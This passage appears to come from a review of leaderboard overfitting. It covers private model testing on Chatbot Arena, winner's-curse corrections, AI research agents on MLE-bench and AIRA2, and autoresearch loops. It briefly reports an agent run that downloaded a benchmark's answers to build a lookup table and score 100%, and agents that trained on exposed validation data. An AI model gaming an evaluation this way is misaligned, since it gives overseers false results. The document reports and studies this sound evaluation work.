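On the Arena's scale, going from a 23.5% to a 49.9% win rate would add about 200 points, far more than luck could plausibly add. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is not reliable evidence about ratings on the Arena itself. That is a fair objection to the exact figure, but 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January, so data from one month should help a model win votes in the next.

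Singh and colleagues read the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. This interpretation is less convincing because a multiple-choice test of knowledge can't show whether answers to open questions have improved. The experiment shows that a developer can raise the proxy score a great deal by training on similar data, but not how much of the gain ordinary users would notice.

LMArena said in a statement reported by The Decoder that it is "a positive thing" if private testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This argument is strongest when a developer releases the model those people voted for.

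### The Llama 4 episode

Meta announced Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. The announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces, listed a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, enough for second place on the leaderboard. TechCrunch reported, in an article quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, that this version appeared to differ from the one developers could download. Meta's material described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality", according to a press report quoted in Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* (2025).

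LMArena responded within days, writing in a statement that Willison quoted on April 8 that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review and promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd by April 12, and that the differences between models were often marginal.

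Luck in choosing among 27 variants can't account for a fall of 30 places. If the variants were equally good and each received 3,000 votes, the highest-rated one would gain about 13 points by chance. In Cohere's live tests, neighbouring models were roughly four points apart, so 13 points would raise a model about three places. The ranked version must have suited the voters much better than the released one did. More votes for the ranked version would have made its rating more accurate, but users would still have learned nothing from it about the model they could download.

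The released model ranked fairly high on another measure. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, it was 15th of the 101 models the research group tracked at the time of its release. Epoch AI's index combines several benchmarks, so its rankings are only loosely comparable with the Arena's.

### What the Arena changed

LMArena soon promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the released model's rating as provisional until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes. It eventually adopted a broader rule. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 18, 2025, it has marked any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. The changelog does not specify how many.

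Other changes made the system easier to check. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models from June 15, 2025, after Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while only 47 were officially retired. LMArena also promised to publish all votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1, 2025. In September 2025 it began filtering out users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In May 2026, after adding a new source of votes, it corrected the ratings for two biases in those votes, including a preference for the answer on the left.

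*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, contains the rules from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) that most directly address the Llama 4 problem. If a developer wants a rating published at launch based on early access through Arena, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make the model publicly available within two weeks. If the tested and released models turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

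The late October 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and still allows several private variants, with no fixed limit. Arena shares the results privately with the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a strict limit, such as three variants at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but it has done neither.

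A rating needs at least 1,000 votes, although Arena says it typically collects more. With only 1,000 votes, the rating of the best of 27 identical variants would be inflated by about 22 points, so the preliminary label is most useful for models with few votes. According to the changelog, Arena also recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards in July 2026, using only votes cast since July 1. Arena gives no reason for the change, but the same procedure would completely remove the inflation from private selection, which makes it a stronger remedy than the label. Arena now also publishes many separate leaderboards, which gives developers more chances to rank first and makes the attacks on leaderboards with several criteria more relevant.

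### How many models could be first

Even without private testing, the top-ranked model may not be the best one. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 ICML paper, examined this with data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranks models by their accuracy on fixed benchmarks. When it resampled the prompts, the reported winner was the best model only 0–58% of the time. These figures apply only to the data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The paper studied Chatbot Arena only in a simulation, where it found the same kind of instability.

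Separate error bars for each model don't solve the problem, because the claim that one model is best involves all the others. The paper instead uses a method called multiple comparisons with the best, which replaces the single winner with a set of plausible winners. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, with replacement, and recalculate every model's score on it.
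2. Record how far the differences between models have moved from their original values.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and find the margin that the largest movement stays within in 95% of the draws.
4. Keep every model that trails the leader by less than this margin.

All models face the same resampled prompts, so an unusually hard draw lowers every model's score and has little effect on the differences between them. The final set should contain the true best model at least 95% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Lottery*, the set contained between 8 and 35 models. A user who picks any of them may lose little, since models that are hard to tell apart are often nearly equal in quality, but the result is more damaging to a developer who claims first place.

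*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) corrects the winning score as well as the ranking. The researchers repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks, find the winner on it, and measure how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the average excess down to the size expected for the full benchmark. They use fewer tasks because ordinary resampling treats small observed leads as real, which makes it unreliable when models are nearly tied. When they chose winners on half of the tasks and checked them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the winning score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points.

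Across 14 benchmarks, the winning score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. Correcting for this overestimate lowers their score to 78.3%. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Thirteen models were in the leading group.

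*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) used another correction to build a set of possible winners from Chatbot Arena data. The set for Bradley–Terry ratings contained only one model, so the leader did stand out. In contrast, The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a case where removing two votes out of tens of thousands changed the leader. Both top models were versions of GPT-4, and the deleted votes were surprising losses to much weaker models. Confidence in first place should therefore depend on the gap to second place as well as on the number of votes.

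Private testing makes a leaderboard lead harder to judge, because outsiders don't know how many variants the winner was chosen from. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants there could be before luck could explain a published lead. This number depends on how similar the variants are, since near-copies tend to be lucky on the same questions. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity should lower the required lead less on Chatbot Arena, where different users test each variant with different prompts.

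Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of 394 leads over the next-ranked model from another developer, 391 were too small to be statistically significant, even assuming no private testing. The first-placed model had a clearer lead of 2.61 standard errors. Under their main assumptions about how similar the variants were, this lead would remain significant if the model had been selected from roughly 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not from 27.

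### The compute behind unreleased variants

The amount of compute developers spend on variants they never release is unknown. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public models, so private testing was common. But some of the unreleased models later became public, and the number of tests does not measure GPU-hours.

The compute needed to produce the variants depends mainly on whether they share a pretrained model. Singh and colleagues say developers typically end up with several versions that differ in their later training or hyperparameters. If Meta's 27 variants all started from the same pretrained model, each needed only some additional training, which usually takes much less compute than pretraining. If Meta pretrained some of them separately, the total could be many times larger. It is impossible to tell which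 happened from the names and ratings of anonymous models.

The number of votes used is easier to estimate. If each of the 27 variants had received 3,000 votes, they would have used 81,000 in total, or nearly 3% of all the votes the Arena had collected by then. The unreleased variants may still have been useful, because they also gave Meta prompts and comparisons that it could use in later training.

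## AI agents in Kaggle contests: overfitting or noisy scoring

A language model that can write and run code can carry out a model search by itself. It writes a program that trains a model, then uses the validation score to decide what to try next. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests how well such AI agents do this on 75 past Kaggle competitions. For each one, the agent receives the description and the data and has 24 hours on one GPU to produce a file of predictions. The benchmark compares the result with the private leaderboard of the human contest and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. In a contest with 1,000 or more teams, for example, a place in the top 10% earns at least bronze. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that win any medal.

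Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret even after a contest ends, so the benchmark's test sets usually come from the public training data. Unlike human entrants, the agents have no public leaderboard. A tool checks only whether their file is valid, so they have to score their programs on the labelled data they have. Any overfitting during the search must therefore be to the agents' own validation data.

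The best agent in the original *MLE-bench* paper had a medal rate of 16.9%. By February 2026, the best entries on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository that had not declared any use of leaked test labels had reached 61.3%. Running an agent once on all 75 contests takes 1,800 GPU-hours. Chan and colleagues also gave one agent 100 hours per contest instead of 24, which raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. But the number of medals sometimes fell as the runs went on, because the agent was not good at picking its best attempt.

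### How an agent searches over programs

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe this kind of agent as a search over programs. The language model can draft a new program, fix a broken one, improve a working one or combine two. Each program calculates its own validation score, normally by 5-fold cross-validation. A search rule then decides which program to work on next. The paper compares three rules:

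- Greedy search always improves the program with the best score so far.
- Tree search treats each new version as a branch of the program it came from. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of Q + c·√(log n₀ / n), where Q is the branch's average score, n is the number of visits to it and n₀ is the number of visits to its parent. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly.
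- Evolutionary search keeps a fixed number of programs, picks parents with probability proportional to their scores, and replaces the weakest programs with the offspring.

With all three rules, the agent finally submits the program with the highest validation score.

### What choosing by test score would gain

Toledo and colleagues ran these agents on the 22 easiest contests, with up to 20 runs per contest. Their best agent used tree search and had a medal rate of 47.7%. To find out how much the agents lost by relying on validation scores, the researchers let them use the secret test scores instead. When test scores guided both the search and the final choice, the medal rate rose by 9.4 points with tree search, 12.4 with evolutionary search and 15 with greedy search.

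Most of this gain came from choosing which program to submit. When the agents searched by validation score as usual and used test scores only for that choice, the medal rate still rose by 9 to 13 points. For tree and evolutionary search, this closed the whole gap. The agents had usually found a better program than the one they submitted. Submitting the three programs with the highest validation scores, and counting only the best result, gained about 10 points.

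In 90-hour runs, greedy and tree search improved at a similar rate until about hour 50, when the medal rate of tree search began to drop. The medal rate of greedy search peaked at about 53% and then fell too, while the agents' validation scores were still improving. Toledo and colleagues concluded that the agents systematically overfit, and that this limits how long they can usefully search.

The figure of 9 to 13 points overstates what a better choice could achieve, because the program with the best test score was probably also lucky on the test set. In the worked example with 100 candidates, if the test set is as noisy as the validation set, choosing by test score would appear to gain 0.45 points. Only 0.20 points of this apparent gain reflect a real loss from imperfect measurement, and the other 0.25 are luck on the test set.

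*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found that the best of an agent's saved versions, chosen in hindsight, scored 0.028 higher than its final version. About half of this difference was grading noise on a single task. Choosing the version with the best development score was no better than keeping the last one.

### A scoring protocol outside the agent's control

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, March 2026) re-examined the decline. The team, which included many of the same Meta researchers, suspected that the scores were unreliable. Each program in the earlier system split the data and calculated its score in its own way, so a mediocre program could win through a lucky split or faulty scoring code.

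One example comes from a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. A program stored the possible outcomes as text but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matching labels and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that selects programs by this score will rank this one best from then on.

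Lucky splits should mainly slow progress, because equal noise doesn't make longer searches harmful in the basic model. Rare bugs can cause an actual decline, just as the rare, very noisy candidates described earlier can. Suppose one program in 500 wrongly reports a perfect score. The chance that a search has produced at least one is 18% after 100 programs, 63% after 500 and almost 100% after 5,000.

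The new system, AIRA2, takes scoring away from the agents:

1. Before the search, the researchers randomly divide the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final choice. Every program in every run uses the same division.
2. The agents see only the training labels.
3. When an agent submits a program, the system runs it in a separate workspace and scores it on the search data. The agent learns the score but never sees the labels.
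4. These scores determine which programs the search builds on.
5. After the search, the system submits the program that scores best on the final 10%, which has had no influence on the search.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench contests, mostly of medium difficulty, with three runs per contest. They mainly report percentile rank, where 100 means first place on the human leaderboard and 0 means last. They also removed one component at a time to see how much it contributed. All the versions below used the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro.

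| Version | GPUs | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the scoring protocol | 8 | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Independent attempts only | 8 | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Full system | 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Full system | 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Without the protocol, performance stalled between 24 and 72 hours. The paper describes this as a decline, but the drop of 0.5 points is far smaller than the standard errors of about 4 points, and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. With the protocol, the average rank rose by 4.2 points over the same period. In the paper's results for individual contests, the average rank rose in 24, stayed at 100 in four and fell in two.

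The protocol's advantage was already 16.5 points after three hours, even though it withholds a fifth of the labelled data from training. Unreliable scores could explain such an early gap more easily than overfitting that builds up over a long search.

### Whether the agents were overfitting

To distinguish noise from overfitting, Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final solution in two ways, using either the search data or unseen data. If the search had overfitted its data, choosing on unseen data should have given clearly better results. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising either way. They concluded that inconsistent scoring, not memorisation of the data, had caused the earlier decline.

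This is good evidence that AIRA2 itself overfitted very little. The two sets are the same size, so they should be about equally noisy, and the main difference between them is that only one guided the search. If the search had produced only overfitted programs, using fresh data for the final choice could not have helped, and test performance would not have kept improving.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the earlier agents. It removed the whole protocol at once, so it cannot show which part helped. Hiding the labels stops a program from training or tuning on the examples used to score it, so the protocol may have prevented overfitting that did occur in the earlier systems. An experiment with a fixed split and visible labels would help separate overfitting from noisy scoring.

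In an independent study, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) let agents calculate and report their own validation scores. Choosing by test score instead would have raised the average rank by 6.8 points for agents that made separate attempts from scratch, but by only 1.9 points for an agent that worked in one long session. They think this is because the long session reused the same validation code, which made its scores easier to compare. In a smaller test, running three sessions in parallel raised the potential gain from 2.8 to 4.0 points. These results support the explanation based on inconsistent scoring, but separate attempts probably also produce more varied programs, and choosing by test score gains more from a varied pool.

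The protocol did not eliminate the gap between validation and test results. With AIRA2, choosing by test score would still have gained about 4 percentile points. This can't be compared directly with the 9 to 13 points of medal rate in the earlier paper, because gaps of about 4 percentile points corresponded to 1.8 points of medal rate in one of Brilliantov's experiments and 8.3 in another. Some of AIRA2's remaining gap must also be due to luck on the test set.

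An agent can overfit even with consistent scoring when there is very little validation data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent looked for a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 tasks from 32 of them. It had results from six models and saw each method's validation error, always calculated the same way. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, while the error on a seventh, unseen model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Nearly all of the apparent progress was overfitting to the six models, although one unseen model is a small test.

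Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute. Their searches covered fairly few programs. They estimate that an ordinary agent running one program at a time can evaluate only about 1 to 20 a day in the more demanding contests, so eight agents would try at most 480 in 72 hours. The worst-case error of an adaptive search grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so a hundred times as many programs could increase it tenfold. Human Kaggle entrants stayed far below the worst case, and agents may too, but a 72-hour experiment can't establish that.

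### Leaks that hidden labels do not stop

The protocol also can't help when the answers are available elsewhere. OpenAI lists several MLE-bench contests whose data files reveal test labels or make near-perfect scores trivial, and three of them are among AIRA2's 30 contests. Without those three, the average rank still rises by about 3.8 points between 24 and 72 hours, so they do not explain the improvement.

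Leaks mattered more when the same team tried AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks based on recent research. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 tasks, but when the researchers read the code, they found problems with five of those results. On a task that involved answering questions about financial reports, one run had downloaded the original data set, including the answers, and built a lookup table. It scored 100%, compared with a published record of 78%. Neither a fixed split nor a separate data set for the final choice would expose a false winner of this kind.

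### Eight GPUs working separately or together

AIRA2 normally runs an evolutionary search in which eight agents, each with its own GPU, share one pool of programs. Whenever an agent is free, it receives a program to improve or, 15% of the time, two to combine. Selection strongly favours high-scoring programs. In a pool of ten, the best has a 45% chance of being selected and the second best 27%.

For comparison, Hambardzumyan and colleagues had the eight agents work separately. Each wrote a program from scratch, submitted it and started again with no memory of earlier attempts. The system kept only the best program, which makes this a form of best-of-N. Results improved quickly, then levelled off, reaching a rank of 65.2 after 72 hours. A single GPU running the evolutionary search reached 63.5 in the same time, a difference well within the margin of error. The independent attempts used 576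 GPU-hours per run and the single GPU used 72. The extra compute mainly saved time, since the independent attempts reached 64.0 after only 24 hours.

When the eight agents shared their results, they reached 76.0 with the same 576 GPU-hours. One likely reason is that a search that builds on good programs can raise the average quality of later attempts, instead of only drawing more from the same pool. Many discarded programs also contribute to later ones, whereas in the independent version they contribute nothing.

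Brilliantov and colleagues found a smaller difference with a smaller budget of one GPU for 24 hours. Independent attempts ranked 2.7 percentile points below the best method that built on earlier ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Each attempt could take up to six hours, which left less time to build on earlier work. In AIRA2, the advantage of sharing results grew from 5.2 points after three hours to 10.8 after 72. Sharing results therefore seems to matter most in long searches with many GPUs.

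### A law of diminishing returns

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula for the average percentile rank P after t hours on N GPUs:

P = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1).

The logarithms have to be base 10 to match the reported results. For eight GPUs and 24 hours, they are 1.81 and 1.60, so g is 2.81 and the predicted rank is 73.8. The actual rank was 71.8. Tripling the time to 72 hours raises the prediction to 78.0. The predicted gain of 4.2 points matches the measured gain and requires another 384 GPU-hours per run.

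The formula can also be used to divide a fixed compute budget. For C GPU-hours, the best number of GPUs is about √(0.54·C), which for 192 GPU-hours means ten GPUs running for about 19 hours. The exact number hardly matters, since the predicted rank is 73.9 with ten GPUs and 73.8 with eight, but a single GPU running for eight days has a predicted rank of only 66.9. This advice applies only to agents that share their results.

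The formula fits the Gemini 3.0 results closely overall (R² = 0.98), but it is less reliable for the benefit of adding GPUs. It predicts that going from four GPUs to eight would add 3.6 points after 72 hours. In the experiment, the average rank was 0.5 points lower with eight, so doubling the compute brought no measurable benefit. With three runs per contest, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Toledo and colleagues had recommended at least 10 runs per contest, and preferably 20, because agent rankings based on fewer runs are unstable. But three runs of the eight-GPU system on all 30 contests take 51,840 GPU-hours, and ten would take 172,800.

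The formula can't show whether much longer searches would overfit, because it was chosen so that performance always rises with compute and eventually approaches 100. Even the approach to 100 is doubtful, because after 72 hours on eight GPUs the system's average rank was still below 13 in three of the contests.

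## Automated research loops that keep only improvements

The simplest research agent works on a single program and keeps a change only if the score improves. The best-known example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026 so that an AI agent could improve the training of a small language model overnight. Hu and Tang showed that noise can in principle lead such a loop to make a program worse while its score rises.

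### One file, five minutes and one score

The project has three main files. One prepares the data and measures the results, and it stays fixed throughout the search. Another contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The last holds written instructions for the agent, which a person can revise between runs. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. Edit the training file.
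2. Train the model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. Read the validation score in bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise restore the previous version.

The five-minute limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Because every run gets the same time, a large, slow model can be compared fairly with a small, fast one. The result also depends on the hardware, since a faster GPU processes more text in five minutes and a different design may then perform best.

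Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made a larger model train 11% faster. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, tried the program on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

Karpathy's agent ran 35 experiments for each change it kept. Kahn does not say what hardware it used, so the amount of compute is uncertain. If each experiment took five minutes on one GPU, the run would have used 58 GPU-hours, or 2.9 per kept change. However, the agent was tuning a 12-layer model, and Karpathy (2025) says in *nanochat* that such a model takes about five minutes to train on eight GPUs. With eight GPUs, the run would have used 467 GPU-hours, or 23 per kept change. At the $3 per GPU-hour that Karpathy quotes, each kept change would have cost between about $9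 and $70.

Some of the 20 successful changes may have been flukes, but probably not most of them. If none of the 700 changes had made any real difference, about six would still have set a new record by chance. Most changes to a working program probably make it worse, so the number of lucky records should be even lower.

Critics told Karpathy that this was only AutoML, the automated tuning that large laboratories had used for years. He replied that older neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. The new loop does use less compute, since even 467 GPU-hours is over a thousand times less than Zoph and Le's first search took, though the tasks and chips differ. But Kahn reports no comparison with an ordinary tuner, or with random changes, given the same compute. Such comparisons weakened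 many claims about architecture search.

O'Reilly published one user's account of a smaller run. The agent ran 40 experiments, keeping nine changes, discarding 28 and crashing three times, and validation loss fell by 5.9%. Then progress stopped. A linter, a program that tidies code, had been resetting one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file. The agent checked only its recorded changes, so it kept testing a program that differed from the one in its log. The user estimates that this wasted about four hours of compute. That figure must include more than training, because 40 five-minute runs take only 3 hours and 20 minutes.

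### What transfer to a larger model shows

The 11% figure comes from a public record of how quickly people can train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Models are judged by their CORE score, which combines 22 language tests, and GPT-2 scores 0.2565. nanochat's *Leaderboard* describes how Karpathy took the changes that a private version of autoresearch had found on a 12-layer model and applied them to a 24-layer one.

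| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours, eight GPUs) | 2.02 | 1.80 |
| Repeated runs | 7 | 5 |
| Average CORE score | 0.2571 | 0.2690 |
| Validation bits per byte | 0.7185 | 0.7181 |

CORE is noisy, and the seven earlier runs ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677 despite identical settings. Their standard deviation was about 0.005, so the rise of 0.012 in the average is nearly four standard errors. The loop selected on a smaller model's validation loss, not on CORE. Fitting only the noise in that loss would not have produced the rise in CORE.

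The record was set with all the changes applied together, so a few good ones could have produced the whole gain while several others did nothing. Removing each change in turn from the larger model would show which ones matter, and each run would take about 14 GPU-hours. The larger model is also only twice as deep as the smaller one. When Wen and colleagues tested new optimisers, the speedups shrank as the models grew.

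The user's largest single gain in the 40-experiment run may not transfer to larger models. It came from halving the batch size, which fits more updates into five minutes. Work on nanochat had already shown that larger models train better with larger batches. The original batch size of about 0.5 million tokens suited a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with 1 million. Copying the smaller batch size to a large model would probably slow its training.

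Each training of the 24-layer model now takes about 1.8 fewer GPU-hours, so it would take between 33 and 265 trainings to save as much compute as the search used.

### A greedy search against more elaborate ones

Since autoresearch builds only on its current best version, it might get stuck where a broader search would not. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared autoresearch with five other agents on 18 research tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or protecting the privacy of its training data. All six agents used the same language model and code editor, and each had 100 validation runs per task. The benchmark scored the version with the best validation result on held-out data. Three repetitions gave 324 searches of about 30 hours each, or roughly 9,600 GPU-hours if each used one GPU.

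The table gives improvements as a fraction of the metric's full range.

| Agent | Type of search | Average test improvement | Validation–test gap | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree | 0.193 | 0.025 | 1.4 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 0.033 | 1.7 |
| AIDE | Tree | 0.178 | 0.027 | 1.7 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 0.045 | 0.9 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains | 0.132 | 0.036 | 2.3 |
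| AIRA | Tree | 0.132 | 0.040 | 1.1 |

Autoresearch practically tied with the best tree search. It did best on tasks where many small edits help, and came sixth of seven agents on tasks where few do. The seven include a new agent that Zou and colleagues designed to begin greedily and branch out when progress stalls, which averaged 0.208. They tested it on the same 18 tasks that had suggested the idea, so its lead may not hold on other tasks.

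Neither the number of tokens nor the running time was significantly associated with test improvement (rank correlations of −0.005 and −0.094). This suggests that using more language-model tokens per experiment doesn't guarantee better experiments. It doesn't show whether running more experiments helps, because every agent ran exactly 100. The correlations also pool tasks on which typical improvements range from about 0.01 to 0.9, and differences this large could easily hide an effect within each task. Autoresearch made about 19% of its gains in the second half of its budget, so later experiments were less productive but still helped.

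The gap between validation and test improvement was small, about a sixth of autoresearch's average gain. The gap counts differences in both directions, so it doesn't directly measure score inflation. The benchmark also records any result below the baseline as zero, so its averages can't show whether a search made true performance worse.

### Rebuilding the winner from 32 tokens

Soon after Karpathy released autoresearch, users asked whether running so many experiments would overfit the validation set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this on eight datasets with agents that follow nearly the same loop. They reason that a search can overfit only if information about the particular validation examples gets into the final model. If a very short description is enough to rebuild that model, it can't contain much of this information.

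They tested this in four steps:

1. An agent called the explorer searches for a good model. It sees a validation score for each attempt but never the validation examples.
2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, another agent reads its log and summarises the winning method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, receives only the summary, some starter code and the training data, and trains its own model.
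4. The researchers compare the two models' validation scores.

One summary for a film-review sentiment task named a pretrained model, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and included an instruction to train until time ran out. Such summaries work because both agents can already use the field's standard methods. For a language model with about 30 non-default settings, a 16-token summary was enough to reproduce the result. An eight-token summary left out the batch size and some other settings, and performance dropped sharply.

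The reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 records with either 32 or 64 tokens. The last two columns below come from a separate test, in which the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best.

| Dataset | Validation items | Records matched with 32 tokens | Final accuracy, one-bit feedback | Guaranteed margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (synthetic) | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 74.9% | 2.1 |
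| Folktables (income) | 50,000 | 4 of 4 | 81.9% | 1.2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 94.3% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 of 8 | 93.9% | 2.5 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 5 of 7 | 66.0% | 2.0 |
| Reward model | 5,000 | 4 of 4 | | |
| CIFAR-100 image generation | 5,000 | 5 of 5 | | |
| WikiText-103 (language model) | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 | | |

"Matched" means that the explorer's score was at most 5% better in relative terms, which is a loose standard on some of these tasks. Reproducers with a blank summary averaged 91.1% on SST-2 and 79.2% on Folktables. The final accuracies in the table are less than 4% better than that, so a blank summary would also have passed. The gene-expression data provide a stronger test, because a blank summary led to only 61.8% there. The language model might have memorised validation examples from the public datasets during its own training, but this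 objection doesn't apply to the gene-expression data, which Bertran and colleagues generated themselves.

### Why a short description limits overfitting

The reproducer never sees the validation data, so a list of M possible descriptions is like a list of M Kaggle submissions fixed in advance, and the same bound applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every resulting model is within

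√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true error, where n is the number of validation items. The smaller the list of possible descriptions, the less room there is for one that happens to suit this validation set.

For summaries of at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, ln M is at most (B + 1)·ln V. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 items, this gives a margin of about 20 points, which is too wide to be useful. The formula counts every string of tokens, although nearly all are gibberish that no agent would write. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model. A close match is evidence that the explorer's model did not overfit either, but does not prove it.

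One-bit feedback gives a much better guarantee, and it applies to the explorer's own models. Unlike Blum and Hardt's Ladder, this kind of feedback never includes a score. Bertran and colleagues work through the case of 50 queries, at most seven improvements and 5,000 items:

1. The first model always counts as an improvement. The history up to the seventh improvement therefore depends only on which six of the other 49 queries were successful, and there are 13,983,816 ways to choose six from 49.
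2. A total failure probability of 5%, divided equally among seven improvements, leaves δ = 0.05/7, or about 0.007, for each.
3. The logarithm of 2 × 13,983,816/δ is about 22.1.
4. The margin is √(22.1/10,000) = 0.047, or 4.7 points.

The first model has only one possible history, and its margin is 2.4 points. If the explorer saw 50 exact scores instead, the same counting argument would guarantee only a margin of about 21 points. The margins in the table use a sharper inequality, which reduces them further for accuracies far from 50%. The actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

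Explorers given only one bit of feedback, a yes or no, did as well as those given full scores, or slightly better, on held-out data from all eight datasets, with three runs per dataset. The useful improvements were apparently large enough to identify without the scores.

For a loop as long as Karpathy's, with 700 experiments and 20 improvements, the same formula would guarantee a margin of about 3 points on a classification task with one-bit feedback and 50,000 validation items. The guarantee doesn't cover autoresearch itself, because its agent sees every score and bits per byte has no fixed upper limit. It also requires the limits on queries and improvements to be set before the search begins.

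### When the agents could see the validation data

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They put the validation examples and labels in the explorer's workspace and told it that its sole objective was to maximise validation performance. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that rewarded memorisation. The agents then trained on the validation data.

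At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The researchers now allowed summaries of 128 tokens, but the reproducer failed to recover any of these 38 advantages. It also fell short at six of the other 64 records, which would be false alarms if a developer used this test to detect overfitting.

This form of overfitting was easy to detect because an explorer that memorises the answers can't pass them on in 128 tokens, and the reproducer has no validation data to memorise. Slight inflation from thousands of honest comparisons could go unnoticed below the 5% threshold. The experiment also changed the access, the instructions and often the data at once, so it can't show how much the aggressive instructions contributed.

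Keeping the validation data away from the agent, as AIRA2 does, is a sensible precaution. Autoresearch relies more on trusting the agent, because it evaluates the model on the machine where the agent works.

### An average that hides a collapse

Kahn quotes Karpathy as saying that agents can work on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Many such metrics leave out something important, and evaluating them on a fresh sample of the same data does not fix the omission.

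Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, describe an agent that tried to improve how a model of the world's vegetation predicts the area burned by fires. The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions where little burns. An obvious remedy is to lower the predictions, but this can also lower them in boreal forests, which do burn. The agent produced two versions of this remedy:

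| Version | Global score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentle | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

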